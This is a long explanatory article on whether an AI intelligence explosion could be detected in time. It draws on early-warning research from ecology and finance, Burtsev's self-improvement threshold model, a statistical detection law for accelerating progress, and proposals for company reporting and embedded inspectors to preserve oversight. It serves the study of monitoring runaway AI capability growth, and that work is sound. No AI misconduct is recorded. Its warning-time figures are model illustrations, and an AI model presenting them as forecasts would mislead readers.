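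Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on that share. OpenAI's 100-fold increase is hard to use without the starting figure. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, notes that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to file standard reports that include how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour.

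## Warning signals before extreme events in other systems

Companies publish too little about their research for outsiders to measure the AI feedback loop directly. But outsiders might notice a warning signal, because some systems behave differently as they approach an extreme event. Researchers in ecology, climate science, finance and engineering have mainly studied slower recovery from small disturbances and accelerating growth with oscillations that come faster and faster.

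### Critical slowing down

A lake can stay clear for decades while fertiliser washes into it, then turn murky within a few seasons. Marten Scheffer and colleagues argued in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009) that lakes, climates and many other systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach such a tipping point, an effect called critical slowing down.

Let x be a system's distance from its resting state and κ its recovery rate. In the simplest model,

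dx/dt = −κx + random shocks.

The recovery time, 1/κ, is how long a disturbance takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size. Researchers can measure it without deliberately disturbing the system, because slower recovery also changes the system's ordinary fluctuations. If the shocks keep the same strength, the variance of x is proportional to 1/κ, so it rises as recovery slows. Autocorrelation, the correlation between x and its own earlier values, also rises.

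| Recovery time | Relative variance | Correlation from one month to the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 months | 2 | 0.61 |
| 10 months | 10 | 0.90 |

The standard tipping-point equation dx/dt = μ − x², where μ is the safety margin, shows why recovery slows. While μ is positive, the system rests at x = √μ and recovers from small disturbances at a rate of 2√μ. This rate falls to zero as μ does. Once μ is negative, there is no resting state, and x falls ever faster, reaching minus infinity in finite time. This kind of tipping therefore ends in hyperbolic growth in the magnitude of x.

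The signal comes late, because the recovery rate has only halved by the time three quarters of the margin has gone. Slow recovery is also hard to measure, since a five-year record covers only six recovery times of ten months each.

### Tipping without slowing down

Peter Ashwin and colleagues, in *Tipping points in open systems* (2012), distinguish three ways a system can tip.

| Cause | What happens | Slowing down beforehand |
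|---|---|---|
| Bifurcation | Gradual change removes the resting state | Expected |
| Noise | A random shock pushes the system out of a stable state | Not expected |
| Rate | Conditions change faster than the system can follow | Not guaranteed |

A waiter carrying a full bowl of soup illustrates the third cause. The soup can stay in the bowl anywhere in the room, but it spills if the waiter crosses the room too fast.

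In *Tipping points: Early warning and wishful thinking* (2010), Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfus Johnsen used a Greenland ice core to look for slowing down before the abrupt warmings of the last ice age. They required variance and autocorrelation to rise together, because variance alone can rise when shocks get stronger. They found no such joint rise and concluded that noise had probably caused the warmings. If so, even a perfect record would have contained no warning of them.

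*Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings, 2012) describes a further problem with studies of past collapses. Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations under constant conditions, so none was approaching a bifurcation, and picked out those that happened to collapse by chance. Many of these still showed rising variance and autocorrelation. A population that collapses by chance has usually had a run of bad luck first, which can look like slowing down.

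The fallacy is to mistake the probability that a collapsing system shows the signal for the probability that a system showing the signal will collapse. Suppose 2% of all systems are about to collapse, and the signal appears in 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Only about 8% of the systems with the signal will then collapse. A researcher who studied only collapsed systems would find the 80% rate but could not calculate the 8%, because it also depends on how often safe systems show the signal.

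### Log-periodic oscillations

Sornette's group looks for acceleration instead. Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, describe a bubble with the log-periodic power law:

ln P = A + B|t − t_c|^α + C|t − t_c|^α cos(ω ln|t − t_c| + φ),

where P is the price and t is time. The other seven symbols are the parameters that the fit has to determine.

| Parameter | Meaning |
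|---|---|
| t_c | Critical time, the most probable end of the bubble |
| A | Logarithm of the price at t_c |
| B | Size of the accelerating rise (negative in a bubble) |
| α | Shape of the acceleration, between 0 and 1 |
| C | Size of the oscillations |
| ω | Frequency of the oscillations on a logarithmic time scale |
| φ | Shift in the timing of the oscillations |

The price stays finite at t_c, but its growth rate becomes infinite. In earlier work on crashes, ω was typically about 6.4, which makes each oscillation about 2.7 times shorter than the one before. Successive peaks might therefore come 269, 100, 37 and 14 days before t_c. The fit is meant to estimate when the bubble will end, whether in a crash or only a levelling-off.

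The theory behind the formula assumes that traders increasingly imitate one another, which raises the risk of a crash. Investors hold the asset only if its price rises fast enough to compensate them for that risk. If a crash would cost them 20% and has a 5% chance of happening in the next month, the price must rise by about 1% that month. As the risk increases, the price must grow faster. The oscillations come from the additional assumption that traders form a network whose pattern of connections repeats at larger and larger scales.

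Engineers apply the same formula to materials. As they increase the load on a rocket's carbon-composite pressure tank, they fit the formula to the energy of the cracking sounds to predict when the tank will break. Sornette reports that the European aerospace industry uses this method routinely. He calls the results excellent but gives no error rates.

### Fits to past crashes

Much of the evidence from finance consists of curves fitted after a crash. Brée and Joseph (2010), in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*, checked this evidence on Hong Kong's Hang Seng index. They counted a peak as the start of a crash if it was the highest point in at least 262 weekdays and the index then fell by at least 25% within 60 weekdays. They found 11 crashes between 1970 and 2008. Nine of these were in the part of the period that Johansen and Sornette had studied, in which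 Johansen and Sornette had identified eight.

Johansen and Sornette had proposed that α and ω fall within certain ranges before crashes. Brée and Joseph found values within those ranges for only seven of the 11 crashes. They also found that Johansen and Sornette had moved the start of four of their eight bubbles, in one case by more than three years, and not always for a clear reason. Moving the start makes it easier to find a curve that fits.

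The fitted dates can also be unstable. For the crash that began in March 2000, the best-fitting curve put t_c 290 days after the peak, while another curve with an error only 5% larger put it nine days after. Only the second curve had a typical ω, so selecting the right date depended more on the proposed range for ω than on the data.

A deeper problem is that the fits often contradict the theory, in which the expected price should never fall during a bubble because the risk of a crash cannot be negative. In 18 of 30 published cases, the fitted curve falls for part of the time. Ruling out such falls limits the oscillations to about 5% of the size of the accelerating term at typical parameter values. Brée and Joseph cite a test by Graf von Bothmer and Meister, who imposed this restriction on fits to the Dow Jones index between 1912 and 2000. Their version flagged only 65 of the 229 periods that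 were followed by a crash within a year.

The Hang Seng test also relies on information that a forecaster would not have had. Each fit stops at the peak, whose date nobody knew at the time. The test also includes only bubbles that ended in a crash, which is the error Boettiger and Hastings warned about, so it cannot show how often the same pattern appears without a crash.

### Forecasts made in advance

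Advance forecasts avoid these problems if researchers report every forecast. In *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?*, Laloux and colleagues (1999) found no convincing theory linking crashes to the critical points of physics. They also disclosed a log-periodic forecast of a crash in Japanese government bonds at the end of May 1995. According to Brée and Joseph, Laloux and colleagues reported two advance crash forecasts, only one of which was correct.

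Sornette describes four forecasts from 2007 to 2009 and counts the first three as successes. In October 2007 he told a conference that a bubble in Chinese shares would end in early 2008. The index fell by 20% about a month later, so he was right about the bubble but dated its end too late. In June 2008 his group analysed oil prices, which peaked on 3 July. The third forecast was about insurance against defaults on debt. The fourth gave 17 to 27 July 2009 as the most likely period for a crash in Shanghai. The Shanghai index peaked on 4 August and had lost more than a fifth of its value by the end of the month.

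These results are better than retrospective fits, but a list of successes means little without the number of attempts. To address this, Sornette's group ran the Financial Bubble Experiment. It scanned thousands of price series, picked the strongest signals and recorded its forecasts in documents. It first published only a digital fingerprint of each document, a string of characters that would change if anyone altered the text. It released the documents themselves about six months later. The fingerprints and the later release together prevented the group from rewriting a forecast or hiding a failure.

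The first round covered four assets. The table gives the period in which each bubble had a 60% chance of ending.

| Asset | Forecast period | Outcome according to Sornette's group |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares | 27 October to 29 November 2009 | Growth stopped in the period, and an 11% fall came later |
| European corporate bonds | 27 October 2009 to 16 January 2010 | Growth had slowed before the forecast |
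| Gold | 5 November 2009 to 25 February 2010 | A 13% fall began in the period |
| Cotton | 31 December 2009 to 16 March 2010 | A 12% fall, then a recovery |

Sornette and colleagues counted Brazil and gold as successes, said the bond bubble had ended before they made their forecast, and considered cotton unclear. But they had not defined success in advance. The fingerprint meant they could not change the forecast afterwards, but they could still decide whether a plateau or a temporary fall counted as the end of a bubble. Gold had passed its December peak by the middle of May 2010, so counting it as a success looks doubtful.

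In the second round, *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2010) identified seven bubbles and gave end dates for four. In the third round, *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky, 2010) identified 27 bubbles in November 2010 and gave end dates for 25. Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky later scored each forecast as 1, 0 or −1, and called the scores "somewhat subjective". At least 15 of the 25 end dates received the top score, and at least three received the lowest.

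The count exaggerates the evidence because the forecasts were not independent. At least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of the last price the group used. Many shares and commodities fell together, so one market-wide fall may account for most of the successes. The end dates for the four assets that clearly had no such correction scored 1, 0, −1 and −1.

The published scores cannot establish that the group's dates were better than chance, which is what the group set out to show. A fair test would compare the forecasts with the same date ranges applied to randomly chosen assets, many of which presumably fell that week too.

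### Dragon kings in electronic circuits

The most direct evidence that a dragon king can be foreseen comes from a laboratory experiment. In *Predictability and suppression of extreme events in a chaotic system*, Cavalcante, Sornette, Gauthier and colleagues (2013) studied two nearly identical electronic circuits, one driving the other, whose voltages and currents vary chaotically. The circuits are synchronized most of the time, but occasionally they diverge in a burst and then synchronize again.

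The small bursts follow a power law, but the largest are more frequent than it predicts. *Using reservoir computer to predict and prevent extreme events* (2020) explains that the largest bursts arise because even a tiny difference between the circuits grows very quickly when all the voltages and currents are near zero. The circuits therefore enter a known dangerous state before an extreme event.

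Cavalcante and colleagues forecast the large bursts from the state of the circuits and suppressed them with tiny perturbations. The timing of a perturbation mattered more than its strength, because a small correction is enough before the difference between the circuits has grown. *Suppression of deterministic and stochastic extreme desynchronization events using anticipated synchronization* (2013) simulated similar circuits on a computer, with a second pair running ahead of the main pair so that there was time to reset the main pair before a burst.

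This precursor is a particular state of the system that researchers already know to be dangerous, rather than slower recovery or an accelerating trend. They learned this from circuits that burst many times and whose equations they know, whereas nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. The experiment shows that some dragon kings can be predicted and prevented, but not that this is true of one that has never happened.

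### Self-improvement as a stability boundary

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the start of self-amplifying improvement as the crossing of a stability boundary, which is where one would expect critical slowing down. Suppose an unexpected discovery puts AI slightly ahead of its expected path. The lead speeds up later research, but it also means that the easy improvements run out sooner. Burtsev compares the two effects with a reproduction number, as epidemiologists do when they count how many people each patient infects:

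R_AI = χa/σ.

Here, a is the potential gain in research productivity from a small increase in AI capability, χ is the share of that gain that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder as capability rises. A small lead fades when R_AI is below 1 and grows when it is above 1.

This threshold is already familiar. If AI systems do all the research and we measure capability by the logarithm of software efficiency, χa and σ equal the λ and β of Jones's idea production function, and R_AI equals r. Burtsev adds an analysis of how a disturbance behaves on either side of the threshold and how delays change the result.

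In the model, research also gets harder as AI approaches the limit of current methods, so the loop can cross the threshold and later fall back below it. Burtsev compares several invented scenarios, placing human-level AI halfway to that limit and superintelligence four fifths of the way. The R_AI values in the table follow from Burtsev's formulas.

| Scenario | R_AI at the start | Highest R_AI | Years to human-level AI | Further years to superintelligence |
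|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21 | 53 |
| Weak amplification | 0.75 | 1.06 | 13 | 12 |
| Transient take-off | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the 24 years to match expert surveys and the strength of feedback to illustrate different outcomes, so the scenarios are not forecasts. But their starting values matter for warning signals, because the loop crosses the threshold from below only in the weak scenario. In the two fastest, it begins above the threshold, so there is no approach to detect.

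### Looking for slowing down in AI research

Burtsev does not discuss critical slowing down, but the equations imply it. Let v be the speed at which capability rises. Without a delay, a small lead fades at the rate

κ = vσ(1 − R_AI).

As R_AI approaches 1, κ approaches zero. In principle, the effects of a lucky breakthrough should last longer as the loop nears self-amplification, and deviations from the trend should grow and become more strongly correlated.

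The difficulty is how long the recovery would take. The table assumes that software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months and that σ is 1, roughly as in Chan and colleagues' calibration. The last column adds Burtsev's six-month delay between an improvement and its effect on research.

| R_AI | Recovery time without delay | Recovery time with six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
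| 0.5 | 13 months | 20 months |
| 0.8 | 32 months | 58 months |
| 0.9 | 65 months | 120 months |

At an R_AI of 0.9, a single recovery would take ten years with the delay, which is longer than the period covered by METR's time-horizon series. A reliable estimate would need many recoveries. The loop might also change too fast for the method to work. If R_AI rose as quickly as the share of research that Claude "leads" at Anthropic, it could pass 1 before the effects of one breakthrough had faded.

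Changes in the pace of research could also hide the warning signal or produce a false one. If R_AI rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while additional computers double v, and there is no delay, κ stays the same, so the loop moves closer to the threshold without recovery slowing down. If progress slows because ideas get harder to find, v falls and recovery takes longer, even though R_AI has not changed.

Comparing laboratories could be even more misleading. Burtsev shows that exchanges between laboratories can make the whole industry self-amplifying when no single laboratory is. Suppose two identical laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own work and 0.5 from the other's. Improvements that both share have a combined reproduction number of 1.1 and grow. A gap between them has a reproduction number of 0.6 − 0.5, or 0.1, and fades quickly. An observer who watched only how fast laboratories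 caught up with each other would think the industry was very stable, even though its overall progress was self-amplifying.

In Burtsev's model, capability keeps rising smoothly through the threshold, whereas a lake turns murky abruptly because its clear state disappears. At an R_AI of 1.1, with the same pace and delay as in the table, a small lead would initially take about seven and a half years to double.

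Self-improvement above the threshold would look more like the accelerating part of Sornette's formula, since growth is hyperbolic when there is no delay and R_AI is constant and above 1. But Burtsev's model has no counterpart to the repeating network of traders that produces the oscillations in Sornette's theory, and any log-periodic signal in AI data would have to be large enough to measure. Without that signal, observers would see only the acceleration, and rapid population growth also accelerated before it ended gently.

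The circuits suggest instead measuring the dangerous condition itself. Burtsev recommends estimating how much each improvement in AI raises research productivity, how much of that gain reaches the next system, how long this takes and how quickly research gets harder. These measurements could reveal that a loop is already above the threshold before the trend visibly changes.

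## How much warning a self-improvement explosion would give

A warning helps only if it leaves people time to act. Warning time runs from when observers can detect acceleration to the singularity in the growth model, the point by which the current pattern of growth must end.

### The remaining-time rule

On a hyperbola, anyone who knows ε can work out the time left from the current growth rate. The equation dA/dt = cA^(1+ε) reaches infinity after 1/(εcA₀^ε), where cA₀^ε is the initial relative growth rate. It contains no calendar date, so the same formula holds at every later moment. If A is now growing at a relative rate of g, then

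time left = 1/(εg).

When growth becomes twice as fast, half as much time remains.

The rule also works with doubling times, because A doubles whenever the time left shrinks by a factor of 2^ε. If the next doubling takes d months, then

time left = d/(1 − 2^(−ε)).

Chan and colleagues use an ε of 0.39, which makes the time left about 4.2 times d. If the next doubling takes 4.5 months, A is growing by 13.5% a month and 19 months are left. With an ε of 0.2, the same doubling time would leave 35 months, so halving ε adds almost as much time as halving the pace of progress.

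| Time left | Next doubling takes | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 19 months | 4.5 months | 1 |
| 12 months | 2.8 months | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 6 weeks | 3.2 |
| 3 months | 3 weeks | 6.3 |
| 1 month | 1 week | 19 |

The doubling time falls by about a week each month. In principle, an observer could plot doubling times against the date and extend the line to zero. But a year before the singularity, progress is only 1.6 times as fast as at the start. METR found a larger increase at Anthropic, 1.9 times, which is consistent with several explanations other than a runaway loop.

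The rule also assumes that AI systems already do all the research and that the supply of computers is constant. As long as people and new computers still drive much of the growth, a short doubling time doesn't imply any particular date.

### Improvements that arrive at random

Research doesn't follow a smooth curve, because good ideas come unpredictably. Li, Gao and colleagues therefore replace the curve with separate improvements that arrive at random. Each improvement multiplies A by 1 + h, and they arrive at an average rate proportional to A^ε. On average, an improvement that doubles A makes the next one arrive 1.31 times as fast, while one that adds 1% to A makes the next arrive only 0.4% faster.

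In this model, an improvement is equally likely to arrive in the next hour however long researchers have already waited. The waits therefore vary widely, with a standard deviation as large as their average. An explosion is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, so this randomness affects only when it happens. How widely the possible dates spread depends on the size of the improvements. Every row of the table uses ε = 0.39 and the same initial pace, equivalent to 15.4% growth a month.

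| Each improvement raises A by | Average date of the singularity | 90% range | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Month 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | Practically zero |
| 10% | Month 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 100% | Month 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| 900% | Month 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

Doubling A takes about 70 improvements of 1%, so short and long waits largely cancel out. When each improvement doubles A, one long wait at the beginning can delay the singularity by many months, and a few short ones can bring it forward just as easily. Large steps therefore make very early and very late explosions more likely than small steps do.

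Not knowing ε adds more uncertainty. Li, Gao and colleagues took one published 90% interval for r, from 0.73 to 2.09, and assumed that the logarithm of r follows a bell curve, which gives a 74% probability that r is above 1. In those cases, the median time to the singularity on the smooth curve is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance that it takes more than ten. The average time is infinite because values of ε just above zero put the singularity arbitrarily far away, so a forecaster using these figures could give a median date but no meaningful average.

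### How soon observers could detect the acceleration

To find out how early anyone could recognise an explosion, Li, Gao and colleagues imagine an observer who sees exactly when each improvement arrives and knows the initial rate of arrival. The observer must decide whether improvements keep arriving at that rate, which gives exponential growth, or whether each one speeds up the next by a known amount. The observer waits for a fixed number of improvements and then decides once, with at most a 5% chance of error in either direction.

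| Each improvement raises A by | Improvements before the decision | Average time of the decision | Pace of progress by then | Average time left | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | Month 6.6 | 1.7 times | 10.1 months | 9.4 to 10.8 |
| 10% | 30 | Month 11.4 | 3 times | 5.6 months | 4.4 to 6.9 |
| 100% | 9 | Month 17.3 | 11 times | 1.7 months | 0.9 to 2.8 |
| 900% | 5 | Month 24.9 | 89 times | 0.3 months | 0.1 to 0.6 |

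If each improvement raises A by 1%, the observer detects the acceleration while most of the time is still left. If each improvement doubles A, the observer detects it after nine doublings, when progress is already more than ten times as fast as at the start. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, progress reaches this point after about 17 months.

The difference comes from how evidence builds up. Let ℓ = ε ln(1 + h), the amount by which each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate. After k improvements, the accelerating process differs from the steady one by kℓ on this logarithmic scale. A single wait is so variable that it adds only about (kℓ)²/2 to the evidence, measured by the logarithm of how much better acceleration explains the wait than steady growth does. Over the first n waits the evidence adds up to about ℓ²n³/6. A reliable decision requires a fixed total, so the number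 of improvements has to grow as ℓ^(−2/3). For errors of 5%, Li, Gao and colleagues find that

n ≈ 3.19 ℓ^(−2/3).

Each improvement multiplies the expected time left by e^(−ℓ). The share of the original time that is left after n improvements is therefore e^(−nℓ), or about

e^(−3.19 ℓ^(1/3)).

For improvements of 1%, ℓ is 0.0039. The formulas then give 129 improvements and 61% of the time left, close to the exact values of 130 and 60%. They are less accurate for large improvements. When each improvement doubles A, they give eight improvements and 13% of the time left, while the exact values are nine and 9%.

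Li, Gao and colleagues call this result a cube-root law. Because of the cube root, the warning time grows only slowly as the steps of progress get smaller. To detect the acceleration with 90% of the time left, the observer would need steps of about 0.01%. With 1% steps, accepting an error rate of 20% instead of 5% increases the warning given by the formula from about 10 months to about 12.

The size of individual improvements matters more than how coarsely people record progress. Suppose improvements of 1% drive progress, but the observer notes only the dates on which A doubles. Each doubling combines about 70 waits, so its length varies by only about 12%, while on average each doubling is 24% shorter than the last. Two or three doublings would then suggest that progress is accelerating. If each doubling instead comes from a single breakthrough, the lengths vary so much that two or three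 doublings are almost useless as evidence. Nobody has measured which case is closer to AI research, and h has no direct counterpart in existing data.

A real observer would also know less than the imaginary one. If the initial rate is unknown, Li, Gao and colleagues expect the test to take about 59% more improvements, though they have not proved this. If each improvement is 1%, the decision would come after roughly nine months, leaving seven and a half months of warning. If the strength of the acceleration is also unknown, no fixed number of improvements is always enough, because the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak.

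The test also assumes that the acceleration starts when the record does. Laboratories have years of ordinary progress behind them, so an observer would have to find when the loop became the main source of improvement. Repeating the test after every improvement would also push the false-alarm rate far above 5%. However, a monitor that could stop as soon as the evidence was strong might reach a decision sooner on average, and direct measurements of the feedback inside a laboratory could reveal more than the dates of improvements do. The table shows the limits of this test only.

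The paper is a preprint from October 2026. Li, Gao and colleagues disclose that AI assistants helped draft the text, develop and cross-check the code, and read the manuscript for technical problems. Most of the paper's formulas for the date of an explosion come from older work on random processes, but the detection law appears to be new, so other mathematicians have had little time to check it. The months in the tables are illustrations, not forecasts.

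### Acting on an uncertain date

In this model, forecasts of the date become more precise as the explosion approaches, but only in absolute terms. After each improvement, the process starts again in the same form but faster, so the time left always has the same distribution when measured in current doubling times.

If each improvement doubles A, the 90% range for the time left runs from 9.7 to 31.9 months when the average is 19 months, and from about one month to 3.2 months when the average is 1.9 months. In both cases the upper end is more than three times the lower end, even though the forecaster knows every parameter. A forecaster who did not know ε at first could learn it from the data, but that would remove a different source of uncertainty.

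This makes the average a poor guide to when a response should start. Suppose a government needs 12 months to put a measure in place and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time. There is a 5% chance that fewer than 2.15 doubling times remain, so it has to begin while doublings still take at least 12/2.15, or about 5.6 months. If it instead relied on the average of 4.2 doublings and waited until doublings took 2.8 months, it would be late more than half of the time.

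The calibration starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so this deadline has already passed when the loop begins. A response that started on the first day would still have an 86% chance of being ready. If the government waited for the statistical test, it would have an average of 1.7 months left for a 12-month task. Chan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the random model. They argue that governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, because an explosion would move faster than normal policymaking.

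Some responses could also delay the explosion. With the λ of 1.4 that Chan and colleagues use, permanently moving half of a company's AI workforce from improving AI to other work would cut the growth rate by a factor of 2^1.4, making the time left 2.6 times as long. The delay is proportional to the time left, so the move would add about 16 months if made with ten months left, but fewer than three if made with 1.7 months left.

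Li, Gao and colleagues also calculated whether the accelerating oscillations that Sornette looks for in financial bubbles could give an earlier signal. In their model, every improvement speeds up all later ones by the same factor, and this repetition makes the average rate of improvements oscillate around its trend when time is measured backwards from the singularity. But for improvements that double A, the oscillation is only about 3 parts in 10^15.

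Random variation would hide the oscillation. Counting N random events leaves a relative error of about 1/√N, so an observer would need around 10^29 improvements to detect it. The oscillation reaches 11% only if each improvement makes progress ten times as fast, which at ε = 0.39 requires each one to multiply A by about 370. Even then, observers could line up the data only if they already knew the date of the singularity, which is what they are trying to predict.

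### How much progress would fit into a year

The speed of an explosion can also be described by how many years of ordinary progress would fit into one year, where ordinary progress means the recent pace from better software and more computing power together. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) put the chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten at about 20%.

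If hyperbolic growth never weakened, these two outcomes would be almost equally likely. Genewein and colleagues estimate that a year of ordinary progress raises effective computing power tenfold. At that rate, three years of progress amount to about ten doublings, and ten years to about 33. With ε at 0.39, the next ten doublings fit into a year once the singularity is 12.9 months away, and the next 33 fit once it is 12.0 months away. A loop that reached the first point would reach the second less than a month later. The gap between 60% and 20% must therefore come from loops that fade or run into a limit.

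That limit is the most speculative part of the estimate. Davidson and Houlden set it by asking various people how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain and having others review the answers. In an online discussion of the paper, one of them agreed that it was fair to want a much wider range, with more weight on very dramatic explosions.

A higher limit on software improvement would make the explosion larger without adding much warning. On the 19-month curve, A reaches 512 times its initial level after 17.3 months, and all further growth happens in the last 1.7 months. People would have almost the same time to prepare whether software could improve a thousandfold or a billionfold, but the consequences of being unprepared would be very different.

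Unlike Chan and colleagues' timetable, the simulations also include an initial speed-up when AI systems take over the research. By the remaining-time rule, if full automation immediately made progress five times as fast, the time left would drop from 19 months to less than four. Such a jump would be obvious to the company's staff, but they could not tell from it alone whether r was above 1.

### Delays for people outside the laboratory

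People outside AI companies mostly learn about progress when a company releases a model. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a company may use a model internally before releasing it, or may never release it and only use it internally.

Developers can also use a released model in ways that outsiders can't see. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes unreleased models from models that developers use internally for privileged work such as AI research. Models in the second group may also be public. Outsiders can test a model's abilities only if it is public, and even then they can't see how much research it does inside the company or how closely people supervise it.

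These delays shorten the warning time by their full length. Suppose a company uses each improvement for three months before release, and outside testers need another month to measure it. With 1% improvements, outsiders would have six months left at the moment of decision instead of ten. With 10% improvements, they would have about a month and a half. If each improvement doubled A, they would reach the decision more than two months after the singularity.

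Outsiders who knew the length of the delay could allow for it. Those who did not, and applied the remaining-time rule to the latest public figures, would always overestimate the time left by four months. That error is tolerable when 19 months remain, but with three months left they would believe they had seven.

In practice the delay can be longer than four months. METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026 found that progress had been faster since October 2025, a year earlier, although a previous estimate had already suggested this. Researchers often need several months of data after a change in pace to distinguish it from an unusually good model.

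A delay inside the research loop increases the warning time. If a company takes longer to put each improvement to work in its research, the loop slows down, and any fixed delay of this kind rules out a singularity. A rule that delayed public release but not internal use would reduce the warning time without slowing the explosion.

### Proposals for more visibility

Chan and colleagues propose that companies send standard reports to governments and independent auditors. They argue that present rules either do not properly cover the internal use of AI for research or do not specify what companies must report. Kwon and Casper (2026) describe one such gap in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. If a law regulates deployment but exempts research, a company may be able to treat an AI system it uses in its laboratory every day as research.

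Several of the proposed reports correspond to quantities in the growth models.

| What companies would report | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Gains in algorithmic efficiency | The current growth rate, g |
| Spending on people, experiments and AI labour | The returns to research effort, r |
| Share of research contributions by AI | How close the loop is to full automation |
| Duration of training runs and experiments | The delay in each pass of the loop |
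| Oversight procedures and incidents involving internal AI | Whether people can still intervene |

The remaining-time rule requires both g and ε, so even if a company reported that AI writes nearly all of its code, outsiders could still be unable to calculate how much time is left. Li, Gao and colleagues' results also suggest that a dated list of hundreds of small efficiency gains would allow earlier detection than a few figures for major models, provided that small gains drive progress.

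Many companies would regard such a list as a trade secret. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics and suggests that companies report some of them confidentially, perhaps with governments combining the figures for the whole industry. Candidates include how companies divide their computing power and how often AI systems take part in high-stakes decisions. Outside researchers could already use public sources to estimate the division of computing power and the number of human researchers.

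Combining companies' figures protects their secrets but could hide an explosion at a single company. If one of five equally large companies tripled its pace while the others kept theirs the same, the industry average would rise by only 40%. Regulators would have to see each company's figures to detect this in time, even if they published only the combined figures.

Periodic reports are also slow compared with the warning times in the detection table. A quarterly report can miss up to three months of acceleration, which is longer than the entire warning time for doubling-sized improvements. Chan, Winter and colleagues therefore also suggest placing independent experts inside certain AI companies to audit or supervise their research. They base this on two American regulators, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at power plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the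 Currency, which supervises banks. Such experts could see unreleased systems, but their warning would help the public only if they could pass it on.

Chan, Winter and colleagues also suggest that independent evaluators test AI systems before companies use them internally. This would give outsiders information before a system began to speed up research, and the testing would lengthen each pass of the loop. It is the only one of these measures that would both improve the warning and slow self-improvement. It would also put a company at a disadvantage against competitors that did not have to wait, so a government would probably have to impose it on all leading companies at once.

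Even with better data, it would still be unclear when to act. Chan, Winter and colleagues concede that the start of an intelligence explosion is hard to define precisely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on automation, but neither has proposed a value at which it would limit its research. Without an agreed value, officials would have to argue about what the figures meant as the time left to act shrank.

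Li, Gao and colleagues suggest tying plans to the current doubling time instead of a calendar date. For the 12-month response, the trigger would be a doubling time of 5.6 months. But estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, or doubling times of about 20 months to 3.6 months. So researchers can't yet say whether AI software has already passed that trigger, even leaving aside how much of the progress comes from AI itself.

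## Whether a smooth hyperbolic take-off counts as a dragon king

AI progress could follow a hyperbola up to a change of regime and still not be a dragon king. Under Sornette's definition, a dragon king must be larger than the distribution of ordinary events predicts, and the process that amplifies it must be weak or absent in those events.

### Smooth growth and a change of mechanism

Neither criterion requires a sudden jump. The bubbles Sornette describes grow smoothly until they end. Sornette and Ouillon also describe random walks, simulated by Werner and colleagues, that contain two kinds of dragon king. One is an abrupt shock, and the other is a steady drift that lasts much longer than any other movement. A smooth take-off would resemble the drift.

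The comparison with bubbles is imperfect, though, because the dragon king in a bubble is usually the crash, and the smooth growth only leads up to it. Sornette and Ouillon, for example, call the 2008 collapse of the oil price a dragon king that followed an accelerating bubble. An intelligence explosion would matter mainly because of the rise, so the closest counterpart to the size of a crash is the total gain in capability while growth is accelerating.

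The mechanism could change as AI systems take over research. Automation raises s, the effect of more capable AI on research effort, and could push r × s × m past 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Acceleration would then no longer depend on hiring more researchers and buying more computers.

Sornette's own examples suggest that a dragon king can arise even if the same equation applies on both sides of the threshold and only a number in it changes. Sornette and Ouillon describe a model fault made of blocks joined by springs and dragged across a surface. The sizes of the slips follow a power law when the springs are soft, but when the springs are stiff, the whole system sometimes slips at once, by far more than the power law predicts. The blocks and the friction are the same in both cases. Some feedback in today's AI progress therefore doesn't rule out a dragon king later.

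The change can also come from connecting processes that are harmless on their own. Johansen and Sornette analyse a model in which technology and capital each help to produce the other. Together they can reach a singularity that neither would reach alone. Revenue, chip production and better software might similarly form a stronger loop together than any of them would separately.

The argument fails if the loop has been above the threshold all along. Under the highest estimates of algorithmic progress, r × s × m already exceeds 1. An explosion would then have the same mechanism as recent progress and differ only in size.

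### Sornette on AI

Sornette has applied his ideas to AI, but mostly to a different feedback. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) call artificial general intelligence an "endogenous amplifier" of human intelligence, power and contradiction. They argue that societies survive conflicting goals partly because decisions are slow and mistakes stay local. Advanced AI, they argue, would remove these delays, so old conflicts would turn into crises faster than institutions could adapt. One of their examples is the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another within milliseconds set off extreme swings in share prices.

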